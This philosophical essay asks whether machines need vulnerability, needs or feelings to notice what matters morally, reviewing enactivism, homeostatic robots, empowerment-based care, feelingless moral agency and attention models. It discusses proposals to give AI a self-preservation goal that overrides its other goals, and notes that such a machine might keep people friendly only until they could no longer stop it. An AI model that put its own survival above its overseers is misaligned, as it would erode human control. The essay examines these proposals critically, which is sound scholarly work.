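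A living cell also makes its own parts. Its enzymes drive the reactions that produce more enzymes and everything else the cell is made of. If that production stops, the cell falls apart. A candle flame can keep itself going for a while, but it doesn't make its parts. Jaeger and colleagues argue that only organisms make their own parts, and that only organisms therefore have goals of their own, the most basic of which is to carry on. They accept that engineers can give a machine goals from outside, and that these may resemble motives, but write that "true internal motivation can only arise from precariousness".

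They apply this to every organism, however simple. A bacterium can even face a conflict when sugar and a toxin lie in the same direction, since it must approach both or avoid both. They don't suppose the bacterium is aware of any of this.

Jaeger and colleagues add a second argument, that no algorithm could fully capture how an organism picks out what is relevant. Chess is a "small world", in their terms, because its rules state in advance everything that could bear on a move. When a cook makes supper for guests, by contrast, the heat of the pan is relevant, but so may be a guest's allergy, a wet patch on the floor or the baby asleep next door. Nobody could write out the full list, and its items have nothing in common except that they matter that evening.

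The cook relies on rules of thumb that let her ignore nearly everything. But a rule of thumb helps only if she has already recognised what sort of situation she is in, which requires picking out its relevant features. A programmer could add a second set of rules for choosing among the first, but those would need further rules to specify which features to consult, and so on without end. The authors compare their result to Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich system of mathematics contains truths it can't prove. They accept that a program can imitate selecting what is relevant, and claim only that it will always miss something.

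The regress is a real difficulty for a system that has to work out what is relevant before it does anything else. The bacterium avoids it because evolution has already tuned its responses, through the deaths of countless ancestors that responded badly. Training might do something similar for a machine. A language model learns many of the features that matter in kitchens from text, without anyone giving it a list. Jaeger and colleagues reply that even an implicit framework comes from outside the machine. But the bacterium didn't choose its framework either. If the two cases differ, it is because the bacterium has something at stake in using its framework, so the argument about algorithms depends on the argument about precariousness.

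It also matters how much of what is relevant a machine would miss. Gödel's theorem hasn't stopped people from writing programs that prove theorems, and human beings miss relevant things all the time, as John does on the subway. A machine that could never capture relevance completely might still notice more than he did. Jaeger would probably regard this as beside the point. In *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, an episode of the Brain Inspired podcast, he treats the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

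For moral perception, the harder question is how a being that cares about what matters to itself comes to care about what matters to others. Even if precariousness is necessary for this, it is far from sufficient. A bacterium has a lot at stake but, as far as anyone knows, does not care what happens to other bacteria.

### Machines with something to lose

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio share the premise that minds grew out of the struggle to stay alive, but they use it to advise engineers. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they complain that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals. They argue that an intelligent machine should have a goal of its own, self-preservation, that takes priority over its others.

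A mammal has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. Feelings such as thirst and pain help by indicating that something needs attention. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) quotes Man and Damasio's remark that "Today's robots lack feelings". Man and Damasio propose to give a robot an artificial equivalent by having it monitor its own condition and act to keep that condition within limits. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect the materials to come from soft robotics, which builds robots from pliable parts, and they also count on recent progress in deep learning.

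The enactivist argument is an objection to this plan. Jaeger and colleagues deny that a control system has goals of its own just because it holds some quantity steady. They regard a robot with a battery gauge as a more elaborate thermostat, because it doesn't make its own parts and somebody else repairs it when it breaks down.

The proposal has a more practical problem, at least as Crable describes it in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from Damasio's university. Engineers would program an AI to treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health". Undesired actions would upset these variables and good actions would steady them. But if the engineers decide which actions damage the machine's health, then "health" is a reward signal under another name, and the goals still come from the engineers.

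Designers could avoid this by making the damage real. If a soft robot tears its skin and water gets in, the water harms it whether or not anyone disapproves of what it was doing. But real damage doesn't depend on whether the robot acted well. A robot that steals a battery ends up with as much charge as one that waits its turn, and a robot that rescues a child from a pond may ruin its circuits. So a designer who wants the machine to have needs of its own has to give up some control over which actions meet those needs.

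Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argue for taking the risk in a short paper in *Science Robotics* (2023). They object that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and performing sympathy, and has neglected affect. They liken a machine with only cognitive empathy to a sociopath, much as Montemayor likened it to a psychopath, and conclude that artificially vulnerable, fully empathic AI is *necessary* to protect people. In Crable's article, Damasio says that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

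The comparison with sociopaths supports this conclusion less than it seems to. A swindler who feels nothing for his victims is dangerous partly because he wants their money. A machine with neither empathy nor greed has no motive of its own to swindle anyone, though it can still do great harm by following someone else's instructions or pursuing badly chosen goals. Making it vulnerable would give it interests to protect, which would make it more like the swindler unless it also gained empathy at the same time and that empathy worked properly. The conclusion therefore depends on how vulnerability is supposed to lead to empathy.

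In the Science News interview *‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*, Damasio also says that robots would need a bit of vulnerability to be conscious. He adds that a computer able to sense departures from its proper state would be on the way to having feelings. This is a further claim, since a machine could have needs without having feelings.

### From damage to empowerment

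Several of the same people have since tried to explain exactly how an agent might get from looking after itself to looking after others. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) starts from ideas in the philosopher Martin Heidegger's work and restates them in the language of reinforcement learning. It offers a framework for research and reports no experiment. Its definitions are easier to follow with a made-up example, such as a solar-powered rover that tests soil on a remote hillside.

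The rover has sensors, a policy (the rule that turns what it senses into a choice of action) and actuators such as its wheels. It is *sensitive* to a state of the world if that state changes how any of these parts work. Grit that scratches the camera lens changes how the camera works, whereas fog only blocks its view. Most simulated agents are sensitive only to rewards, which change their policy. Nothing in their world can disable their sensors or actuators. The paper treats this as the minimal case of Heidegger's being-in-the-world, in which an agent is part of the environment it acts on.

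A *terminal state* is one that no action can get the agent out of. Losing a simulated game usually isn't terminal, because the programmer resets the game and the agent plays again. The rover lying at the bottom of a ravine with a flat battery is in a terminal state if nobody is coming for it. An agent that faces such states is *mortal*. Its *health* is the likelihood that it will avoid terminal states for a given period, and it is *vulnerable* to the extent that changes in its own parts make terminal states more likely. The scratched lens is one such change, because the rover may now fail to see the ravine.

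Doing nothing won't keep the rover safe, because dust settles, joints wear and batteries lose their charge. The argument draws on the second law of thermodynamics, which says that disorder in a closed system never decreases. Some changes are harder to undo than others. Screwing the lid back on a jar is easy, but putting a smashed jar back together takes enormous effort. A terminal state is the extreme case, because no effort by the agent could reverse it. A mortal agent that drifts towards such states must spend energy to avoid them, which gives it a homeostatic drive. When the agent predicts that its chances are getting better or worse, the change works as a positive or negative feeling would. Bad predictions that it can't quickly correct amount to stress, which signals that it should revise its habits.

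*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. In the simplest case, where every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. If the rover can reach four different places with its next move, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A jammed wheel that leaves only two places within reach cuts this to 1 bit. In the ravine, every action leaves the rover where it is, so there is only one outcome and its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

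Christov-Moore and colleagues infer that an agent with more empowerment can generally expect to survive longer, because it has more ways of getting out of trouble. They link this to Nietzsche's will to power. An agent's empowerment depends on the period over which it is measured. A sleeping animal has few options for the next hour, but it would have fewer next week if it never slept. Similarly, a person who spends her savings on an operation she needs has fewer options now but may have more later.

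The authors suggest ways of building all this into simulations. A programmer could add noise to an agent's camera as damage accumulates, weaken its motors as its energy falls, or limit its computing when it overheats. They admit that whatever allows an agent to adapt also allows it to come to harm. A small child's surroundings, for example, can change her a great deal, for good or ill, and this is how she becomes an adult who can cope without her parents.

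The strict definition of a terminal state is awkward to apply to machines that can be backed up. If the rover's makers can load a copy of its memory and policy into another body, falling into the ravine destroys one body but perhaps not the agent. The makers would have to either keep no backup, which sounds reckless, or accept that the rover isn't mortal in the sense the theory requires. They could also try to hide the backup from the rover, but then its vulnerability would depend on a false belief.

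### From looking after oneself to looking after others

So far the rover looks after only itself. Christov-Moore and colleagues define care as activity that supports the wellbeing and survival of oneself and others, and that comes from the agent's own drives instead of an outside reward. They think care begins when things matter to the agent. An agent whose time may run out has a reason to do one thing now and leave another for later, and it might come to extend this concern to others in the same position.

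A rover's concern for itself might extend to others through prediction. A rover that shares the hillside with other rovers has to anticipate what they will do, and it may adapt its model of its own body to do so. It will then represent another rover's jammed wheel in much the same way as its own. The authors think this could make the two rovers' interests overlap. But prediction alone only guarantees that one rover knows what state the other is in, and it could know this without caring, just as a blackmailer can understand what his victim fears without caring about the victim.

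Cooperation is a second route, because rovers that share power and information can all do more than each could alone. A third, more speculative route is for an agent that will eventually die to carry its striving further by helping others who will outlive it, in effect expanding its self to include them.

An obvious objection is that self-preservation gives an agent as much reason to use others as to help them. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent that forces another to serve it may gain empowerment at the other's expense, and they expect the outcome to depend heavily on the environment. They reply that when agents depend on each other, keeping oneself going will often involve keeping the others going. Care would then be a good general strategy for anything that has to maintain itself against decay.

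An example with invented numbers shows how far this reply applies. One rover finds another with a jammed wheel. If it frees the wheel, the second rover will clean the dust off its panel, and the helper will gain a net 2 units of energy. If it takes the second rover's battery instead, it gains 5 units and the second rover stops working for good. A rover that considers only its own energy will take the battery if they will never meet again. If they will meet and help each other on ten days, helping is worth 20 units, so the rover helps. But when only two days are left, helping is worth 4 units, so it takes the battery.

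That looks like prudence. The rover behaves well only as long as it needs the other one. *Care* ordinarily means something that continues after the need ends. A woman who looks after her dying father gets less and less back from him, and people would think it odd if she took that as a reason to stop. *Caring animals and care ethics* describes the empathy care ethicists have in mind as "feeling with" another, directed towards that other and not oneself.

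The prudential reading also makes the proposal a poor basis for trusting machines. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that people now maintain, at great expense, the hardware on which artificial agents run. A machine that wanted to survive would therefore have good reason to keep people well and friendly. That reason would weaken as the machine learned to repair itself, just as people were losing the power to stop it.

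Christov-Moore and colleagues could give a better answer, which is that a motive can differ from whatever produced it. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped parents to pass on their genes, but a father who sits up all night with a sick baby isn't thinking about his genes. Similarly, a long history of interdependence might leave an agent with a direct concern for others that it would keep even when it no longer benefited from it. Christov-Moore and colleagues look to evolution for evidence, and expect that something similar might happen in artificial versions of it. But evolution among vulnerable animals has also produced cuckoos, tapeworms and ants that enslave other ants, so shared vulnerability can't by itself explain why care should develop. Experiments with simulated agents that have needs can test which conditions favour care.

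If the rover expands its self to include another and helps it for that reason, it is still looking after itself. Damasio's wording, in which the AI treats harm to others as harm to itself, raises the same problem. A person who can't bear to see someone in pain can get relief by helping or by leaving the room. Vetlesen avoided this by holding that the two people remain distinct in empathy. On his account, the nurse is moved by the danger that the man with chest pain will die, so she would gain nothing by ceasing to know about it.

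The rover's help would look more like care if it also counted the other rover's gains and losses. Suppose it gives them half the weight of its own. Freeing the wheel saves the other rover 4 units, so helping is worth 2 + (½ × 4) = 4. Taking the battery makes the other rover lose 10 units, so theft is worth 5 − (½ × 10) = 0. The rover now helps even if the two will never meet again.

But a programmer could put the same weight into a machine that needed nothing. It would have no battery to lose and no reason to steal one, and it would still free the wheel. Defenders of the vulnerability view have to say that this machine wouldn't care about the other rover, because a number in a calculation doesn't matter to something for which nothing can go badly. They then have to explain why the same number would matter to a rover with a battery to lose, since the number stands for the other rover's loss,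 not its own.

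## The view that needs are not required

Some people think a machine could recognise what matters to others, and respond well to it, with nothing at stake itself. A rover that needed nothing and still freed another rover's wheel would not puzzle them, though it would puzzle anyone who thinks that only vulnerable beings can care. They support their view with different claims. Some deny that a moral agent has to feel anything. Others hold that only a machine's behaviour matters, or that it could learn from human writing what matters, or that engineers could build the right kind of attention into it. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. For example, a person might think that a language model has learned to notice suffering and still deny that it is a moral agent.

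### Acting for moral reasons without feeling anything

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines computer scientists and philosophers trying to build a robot that is a moral agent. She defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly something that can act from moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. The team can give the robot any sophisticated capacity except phenomenal consciousness. Semler argues that they could succeed, though the robot would still need access consciousness.

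The robot must first be able to act intentionally. On the standard theory, its beliefs, desires and intentions must cause its actions in the right way. Semler argues that an agent can have these states without feeling them. A woman who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything. A teacher can want a marker pen without any feeling of longing.

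The robot also needs moral concepts. Pain is a hard case, because feeling it seems to be part of knowing what it is. Semler accepts that the robot would lack that part of the concept. But it could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. She thinks this third-person concept of pain is enough for the robot to know its obligations. People use the same concept when they think about somebody else's pain.

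Responsiveness to moral reasons comes closest to what Joan showed on the subway. The robot must pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons, and change its decision when the reasons change. In one of Semler's examples, a man called Aleks can take a quick path home, on which he would injure a bystander, or a slower one on which he would injure nobody. Noticing the bystander is different from counting the injury against the quick path. Someone might know that hurting people is wrong and still be bad at reading faces. Semler argues that it doesn't matter whether an agent learns of the morally relevant features by sight, by reasoning or by being told.

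Semler admits that without feelings, people might find it hard to spot moral situations in time to do any good. This is a large concession about moral perception, because a robot that had to check every passenger against a definition of discomfort might not notice the woman's before she got off. A quick process without feeling could perhaps do the same job, but Semler's argument doesn't include one.

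Finally, the robot must understand why things are right or wrong. Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as following someone's explanation, putting it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. None of these obviously requires feeling. The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that a competent moral agent needs at least some sense of what pleasure and pain are, even if it hasn't felt every kind. Semler replies that such a sense helps less than it seems to, because having been sad doesn't enable a person to understand someone else's depression. People also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though nobody can imagine what its suffering is like.

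The octopus example doesn't quite answer Véliz. Perhaps people need to feel pain themselves only once, to learn that it is bad, and can then apply the lesson to creatures very unlike themselves. Semler could reply that the robot might learn this from other people, and the disagreement would then be about whether learning it second-hand is enough. Semler grants that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She concludes, more cautiously, that those who insist on consciousness now need to explain what it adds.

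Even if Semler is right that moral agency doesn't require feelings, it could still require needs. One of her examples is the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a human but feels nothing. A zombie that had hurt someone could explain why that was wrong and offer compensation, and Semler sees no good reason to deny that it would be responsible. But a zombie still needs food and can starve. Someone could therefore accept her whole argument and still think that caring depends on being precarious, whether or not one feels anything.

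Part of Semler's argument does extend to needs. She says that her robot could want other people to be well off, and might have more desires about others than about itself, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying selfish ones. She relies on a popular theory that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. If that theory is right, the weight a rover gives to another rover's losses is at least a simple desire, whether or not the first rover has a battery to lose. Jaeger and colleagues would reject the theory because they think true motivation arises only from precariousness, so their disagreement with Semler about morality starts with a disagreement about what a desire is.

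People blame a company for poisoning a river, though few believe that companies are conscious. Semler doesn't use this case to show that a moral agent can lack consciousness, because a company has conscious members, and a critic could say that their consciousness makes it an agent. She leaves open whether companies are moral agents and says only that, if they aren't, lack of consciousness isn't the reason. Companies are an even worse model for an agent without needs, because their employees have needs and a company that runs out of money ceases to exist.

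### Morality without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders went further in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). Semler cites their view as "mind-less morality", in which mental states play no role. Fabio Fossa summarises their criteria in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), which defends research on moral machines. Under these criteria, an agent must be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Its actions count as moral actions if they can cause moral good or evil, regardless of who decides what is good or evil.

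An insulin pump could plausibly meet these conditions. It measures a patient's blood sugar, sets the dose without waiting for a doctor, and adjusts its own rule as it learns how she responds. Its doses can keep her alive or kill her. Calling the pump a moral agent is somewhat useful because people can then assess what it does without first settling whether it has beliefs, but the pump does not notice the good or evil it does.

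A critic will therefore say that Floridi and Sanders have changed the subject. Semler calls accounts like theirs highly revisionary and holds her robot to a more demanding standard, although she adds that her conclusion would be easier to reach if such accounts were right. Fossa answers that the definition belongs to engineering, where it helps people design machines. In philosophical terms, he would call such machines morally sensitive tools, whose morality lies "entirely in our eyes and hands". That is a sensible description of the pump, but it gives up the claim that the pump is a moral agent in the sense Montemayor and Semler discuss.

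### Whether good behaviour is enough

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, the critics to whom Poulsen and colleagues reply, thought that people who only wanted machines that didn't hurt anyone should talk about safety rather than morality, and that if they wanted a machine that truly cared, only a human being would do. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, reject both options. They "only require that the machines behave in an ethically responsible manner", which they think goes beyond avoiding harm. For example, a robot looking after a small boy should push him over if he is about to run in front of a car, even though this hurts him a little.

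The Andersons doubt that one needs feelings to behave well, and point out that people often behave badly because their feelings carry them away. They would prefer robots without emotions, so long as the robots recognise the emotions of others and respond properly. They also think it wrong to make a frail or very young person believe that a robot has feelings for her.

The Andersons don't claim that such a machine would be a full ethical agent. It would lack whatever makes people responsible for their actions, and they are glad of this because the blame for its mistakes would stay with its designers and builders. So they could agree with Montemayor that no machine is a full moral agent and still think he asks for more than a patient needs from her robot.

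Their method starts with cases on which ethicists agree. A program uses these cases to learn a principle for deciding which duty should prevail when the machine's duties conflict. Suppose an old man asks his care robot for a fourth glass of wine. Respect for his wishes favours bringing it, and the duty to prevent harm may count against it. If his doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, the robot contacts her instead of bringing the wine. The robot also has a duty to keep its battery charged, but only so that it can perform its other duties. Man and Damasio, by contrast, wanted a machine that put its own preservation first.

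Another contributor, the philosopher Alejandro Rosas, thinks that biology has given people both a bias towards themselves and a capacity for impartial morality, and that engineers should give machines only the second. On this view, a machine's lack of needs is an advantage, because the machine has no interests of its own to set against its patient's.

The most serious worry is that a machine may behave well only by luck. Suppose a care robot has learned to call a nurse whenever a patient groans. On a ward where everyone in pain groans, its record is perfect. But if a stoical man has a heart attack and doesn't groan, the robot won't call a nurse, because it was responding to groans rather than pain.

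The Andersons have a partial answer. Their robot acts on an explicit principle, so an inspector can read the principle, look at the cases that led to it and see what it takes into account. They also report that machines in their projects have behaved ethically in situations nobody anticipated. They wouldn't let a machine act alone where ethicists disagree. But their principle ranks duties only once the robot has recognised which duties are at stake. If the robot doesn't detect the stoical man's pain, even a perfect principle won't help him. A neural network with no such principle written down is also much harder to inspect.

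A robot's good conduct also depends on the luck of nobody interfering with it. The roboticist Alan Winfield reports in the same paper that he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code. A kind person's character is presumably harder to reverse, because it is bound up with many of her habits and attachments. But giving the robot needs wouldn't have protected it from the edit. Building its good conduct into more of its workings might have, and that doesn't obviously require needs.

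### Sensitivity learned from human writing

The robot that listens for groans has learned too little about pain. A system trained on a large part of what people have written might learn far more, and there is a simple argument that it could pick up their sensitivity as well. People write about what matters to them. A woman who has carried heavy shopping on a crowded train knows how it makes the arms ache, so if she describes someone else doing it, she is likely to mention the arms and leave out the pattern on the seats. Many other writers have drawn on their own pain and hunger in choosing what to mention. A model that learns to predict their text has to learn the pattern in those choices, for example that a sentence about a tired woman standing with two full bags is more likely to be followed by an offer of a seat than by a remark about upholstery.

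On this argument, other people's needs shaped the model's sensitivity, rather than its own. Similarly, a reader can learn from a guide which mushrooms to avoid without being poisoned, but somebody had to be poisoned for the guide to exist. This fits with Semler's view that people form concepts mainly by meeting examples of their use, and that an agent could acquire moral concepts from examples or definitions without emotion.

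There is some evidence that patterns of word use reflect moral distinctions. Bombaerts and colleagues review studies of embedding spaces, in which words with similar uses have vectors close to each other. Researchers have found implicit moral values in these spaces, measured fairness along lines through them, and used the associations between words to predict people's moral judgements. These results make it plausible that text carries information about what matters, but they don't show that a model will use that information when nobody has asked a moral question.

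One reason for doubt is that a writer has usually done the noticing already. The aching arms are in the story because the writer thought them worth mentioning, whereas Joan had to pick them out from a carriage full of coats, noises and advertisements that a novelist would probably leave out. A model might therefore learn how people respond to the details a writer has selected without learning to select them. But in plenty of writing, the important detail is easy to miss. In a letter to an advice column, it may be a passing remark in the fourth paragraph, and the columnist's reply shows that she noticed it. Experiments would be needed to find out whether models have learned to do the same.

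A deeper problem arises where the writing is missing or wrong. Huck Finn noticed Jim's dignity although nearly everyone around him denied it. A model trained only on the newspapers and sermons of Huck's town would presumably have learned the town's opinion. Huck could also draw on having shared a raft with Jim and having felt frightened and lonely himself. Infants and animals leave no writings. When a new technology causes a new kind of suffering, the first victim knows the suffering is bad before anyone has described it.

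But needs don't reliably fill these gaps either. Huck's neighbours could all get hurt and go hungry, yet most of them still overlooked what mattered about Jim. A doctor learns of a strange new side effect from his patient's complaints, not from his own vulnerability, and a machine could listen to her too. A model also learns from descriptions of what people did, not only from judgments about them, so it might learn from an account of Jim's kindness something that the town's preachers denied.

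The argument from borrowed sensitivity is weakest when the victim can't complain and nobody has written about anything similar. In such cases, a person's own experience of pain may make her suspect that something is wrong, though it may also mislead her if the creature is very different from a human being. This advantage is much narrower than the one Montemayor and Vetlesen claim for beings with needs and feelings.

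### Building moral attention into a machine

Engineers might prefer to design machines to notice moral situations, as Berberich and Diepold proposed in 2018, rather than rely on whatever a model happens to pick up. They pointed out that people given a thought experiment are told in advance that a moral choice is coming, whereas people in real life are not. A robot riding on a bus has nothing to decide until an elderly woman gets on and finds no free seat. The difficult part is to realise that this has happened, and the robot has to do so quickly. A self-driving car also has little time to consider the ethics when a ball rolls into the road.

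Their model is the saliency map used in computer vision, which scores the parts of an image by how much they stand out and directs the system to the highest score. Red things score highly, as do objects at an odd angle. Berberich and Diepold suggest adding a moral score. Suppose a man in a red coat scores 5 for visibility and the elderly woman, in grey, scores 1. If there are free seats, her moral score is 0 and the robot looks at the coat. If there are none, her moral score is 6, her total is 7 and the robot looks at her. (The numbers are invented, but the dependence on free seats is theirs.)

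Hutton objected that being aware of a wince does not yet mean being aware that it matters. The map partly answers this objection, because the woman's score depends on whether her situation calls for anything, not just on how she looks. But the designers have to tell the robot about the seats, and they would also have to tell it that a soaking wet seat is no use and that she may prefer to stand if she is getting off at the next stop. Jaeger and colleagues would say that such a list never ends.

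An AI could instead learn where to direct its attention from examples. Researchers in computer vision record where people look and train a network to predict it. On a bus, such a network would learn from passengers like John as well as those like Joan, and from the many who, as Berberich and Diepold remark, take out their phones as soon as they get on. Berberich and Diepold suggest learning from moral exemplars instead. The lives of the saints and heroes of antiquity provide too little data, so they would ask large numbers of people to act in test situations. They expect participants to behave better than usual because they would know they were being recorded.

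Berberich and Diepold want to keep emotion because they think an emotion of care gets people to the right conclusion faster than reasoning would and also pushes them to act on it. But if emotion contributes only speed and a push to act, a high score that triggers an action could supply both. Vetlesen would reply that the score only points the robot's camera and that the robot still has no interest in the woman.

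Bombaerts and colleagues (2025) propose a way to build Murdoch's idea of attention into language models. They start from the changes in the mother-in-law's vocabulary, such as the one from "noisy" to "gay", in the old sense of cheerful. Subtracting the vector for "noisy" from the vector for "gay" in an embedding space gives the direction of the change, which they call a "loving attention vector". They average four such vectors and suggest adding the result to the model's representation of a person.

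The following example uses made-up vectors with only two numbers, the first for approval and the second for liveliness.

| First description | Later description | Change |
|---|---|---|
| vulgar (−3, 1) | refreshingly simple (2, 0) | (5, −1) |
| undignified (−2, 1) | spontaneous (1, 3) | (3, 2) |
| noisy (−2, 3) | gay (2, 3) | (4, 0) |
| tiresomely juvenile (−3, 2) | delightfully youthful (1, 3) | (4, 1) |

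The average change is (4, 0.5). If the model represents the daughter-in-law as (−2, 2), adding this change moves her to (2, 2.5), a favorable representation. But adding it also moves a swindler from (−3, 1) to (1, 1.5), which is favorable too.

Murdoch's gaze is meant to be both just and loving. When the mother-in-law looked again, she might have found that she had been right about her daughter-in-law the first time. A fixed vector can't allow for that, because it adds the same amount whatever the person is like. Bombaerts and colleagues expect that a simple average will prove too crude, and they don't want a model that always speaks nicely. A better version would have to make the change depend on evidence about each person. But then most of the moral judgment would lie in weighing that evidence, and the vector would only record the result.

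Some of their other suggestions avoid this problem. Engineers could add small trainable modules, called adapters, that alter the queries in self-attention, so that a model processing a text about refugees gives more weight to signs of vulnerability or injustice. This would change how the model weighs details without fixing its conclusions. Engineers could also penalise morally insensitive answers more heavily in training. Bombaerts and colleagues describe the paper as work in progress and acknowledge that its framework lacks empirical validation, so it is unclear whether any of this would make a model notice more.

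### Virtues unlike ours

These proposals all try to reproduce what a good human would notice. Dorobantu (2024), in *A for Artificial, but Also Alien*, suggests that a machine might have real virtues unlike ours. He assumes for the sake of argument that an AI could be conscious and could choose among courses of action. Its body, senses, memory, sense of time and needs would still be very different from ours. He therefore takes a middle position, that a moral agent might have needs, but not necessarily human ones.

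An AI's perception could be strange and sometimes better than ours. Dorobantu reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's prediction that robots will detect people's breathing and heart rate from small disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. A robot like that might detect the distress of the stoical man on the ward before any nurse did. It would have to learn to distinguish his distress from the racing heart of a visitor who had just run upstairs.

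Dorobantu imagines several virtues such a being might have. It might have unbounded empathy, and consider the emotions of a great many people, or of several species, at once. It might be almost infinitely patient. It might also keep its old commitments after coming to understand the world quite differently, and he thinks people would find this virtue the easiest to recognise.

He has doubts about his own examples. People empathise with someone who is hurt partly because they have been hurt themselves, so a display of empathy by a machine that has never been hurt would be "eerie and even deceitful". Patience in people means overcoming the urge to hurry, and he thinks something is missing in a machine that has no such urge.

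The complaint about empathy applies only if the machine pretends. A doctor who says "I've never had this, but I can see that it frightens you" isn't deceiving anyone. The complaint about patience is harder to answer, because patience seems to require that waiting be a burden. A stone that lies in a field for a thousand years isn't patient. Virtue may not require a struggle, since Aristotle thought it better to have no bad desires than to resist them, but his temperate person still has appetites. Courage, similarly, seems to require that one can be harmed. Fairness doesn't seem to require burdens or vulnerability, and on the face of it neither does noticing that someone else is in trouble.

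## Whether human moral perception depends on feeling and need

If a machine with no feelings could notice that someone is in trouble, noticing can't depend on feeling. We can test this indirectly by studying people who lack a particular feeling that most of us have. One woman watches horror films without fear, and a few people have never felt pain. What they still notice suggests what the missing feeling does for everyone else. Philosophers disagree about what to expect. Vance and Werner think well-directed attention is enough for moral perception, while Hutton thinks emotion is needed too.

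### What attention leaves out

Vance and Werner avoid the claim that people literally see cruelty, partly because cruelty doesn't seem to have a distinctive look. A thing must also affect our senses for us to perceive it, and on a common view moral properties don't cause anything. A wince has a distinctive look and affects the eye, so attention to winces raises neither problem.

Hutton agrees that attention explains why Joan notices the woman with the bags, but he argues that it can't give anyone moral knowledge. One reason is that much of what makes an action wrong can't be seen or heard. A politician may use a phrase that sounds harmless to most of the audience but signals contempt for a racial group to the rest. A listener who didn't know the phrase's history could attend to every word and still miss the contempt.

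His other reason is that noticing a wince isn't enough to know that it was wrong to cause it. A person also needs a moral premise, such as that it is wrong to hurt people carelessly, and attention can't supply that premise.

Vance and Werner could reply that most people learn the premise as small children. Joan would then need only attention, because her parents have already taught her the premise. Hutton would presumably say that this moves the problem to her parents, and that philosophers turned to moral perception hoping to find out where moral knowledge starts. If Hutton is right, somebody must have found out that hurting people is wrong by some means other than attending to winces, but other people could then have learned it from someone who already knew.

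Hutton also thinks that attention can't explain why an experience sometimes overturns a person's moral beliefs. His example is Leo Tolstoy, who as a young man believed in an ethics of progress that sometimes justified executions. Then he watched one in Paris. As the head fell into the box, he understood "not just with my intellect but with my whole being" that no theory could justify it. Yet Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine does, and learning that a severed head makes a noise when it lands would hardly have given him an argument against his theory. Hutton concludes that attention to these facts alone would not have undermined the theory. Whatever changed Tolstoy's mind must have had moral content of its own, and Hutton thinks it was horror.

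Horror is the natural explanation for Tolstoy's change of mind, but attention and existing beliefs could also explain it. He may already have believed that killing a helpless man is terrible, and his theory may have outweighed this belief only while he thought about executions in the abstract. Watching one could have drawn his attention to the belief. Tolstoy's remark about his whole being counts against this intellectual explanation, though he wrote it years later. In any case, Hutton's argument requires some state with moral content. He chooses emotion because people plainly have emotions, but he doesn't show that no other state would do.

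Hutton accepts that emotions can also be wrong. Some people grow up to feel disgust at harmless sexual preferences. He thinks unreliable emotions can still lead to knowledge if a person stays alert to reasons for doubting them. In an invented example, a woman has 100 moral emotions, of which 60 fit the situation and 40 don't. If she believed them all, she would be right 60% of the time. If she instead found a reason for doubt in 35 of the 40 bad cases, and mistakenly found one in 5 of the 60 good ones, she would be left with 55 true beliefs and 5 false ones, and be right 92% of the time. But this depends on her finding reasons for doubt. In Huck Finn's town, where hardly anyone questioned the general contempt for Jim, she might have caught only 5 of the 40 bad cases. She would then have had 55 true beliefs and 35 false ones, and been right 61% of the time.

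Finally, Hutton argues that emotion explains attention itself. If a remark makes someone angry, her anger keeps her attention on the speaker while she takes in more. She may then see his wry smile, realise that he was teasing, and calm down. This is plausible, but something must have picked out the remark before she became angry. Hutton allows for this in a note, saying that the first flicker of emotion presumably depends on some monitoring that comes before attention. So emotion may better explain why attention stays on something than why it went there.

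Feeling could contribute to moral perception in at least three ways. It might be necessary, so that nobody without it notices what matters morally. It might guide attention in people who have it, although something else could guide attention instead. Or it might only help people learn more quickly what to look for, and no longer be needed once they have learned.

### Moral words, bad reputations and first looks

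In a 2014 experiment that Vance and Werner describe, Gantman and Van Bavel flashed words on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is barely long enough for them to be consciously seen. A second image then covered each word so that no trace of it lingered on the retina. Some of the words were moral, such as "justice", "victim", "hero" and "evil", and the rest were non-moral words that were as long and as common in English. Participants identified the moral words more often and more quickly.

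The experiment bears on whether feeling guides attention, because moral words also tend to be emotional. Gantman and Van Bavel accounted for how positive or negative each word was, how extreme it was and how much it aroused people. The moral words scored higher on all three measures, but this didn't fully explain their advantage. Taken at face value, that counts slightly against Hutton, since a word's moral meaning seems to have helped in addition to its emotional force. But three measures are unlikely to capture everything people feel about a word like "victim".

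There may also be an explanation that involves neither morality nor feeling. Moral words are related to each other, so reading "victim" may make it easier to read "justice" a moment later. If an experiment mixed kitchen words with unrelated ones, "saucepan" might well help people to read "kettle", but this wouldn't show that they have a special sensitivity to kitchens. Matching the words for length and frequency doesn't rule out this explanation. Hutton cites a 2016 paper by Firestone and Scholl called *"Moral Perception" Reflects Neither Morality Nor Perception*, and says that no experiment has yet shown that people literally perceive moral properties.

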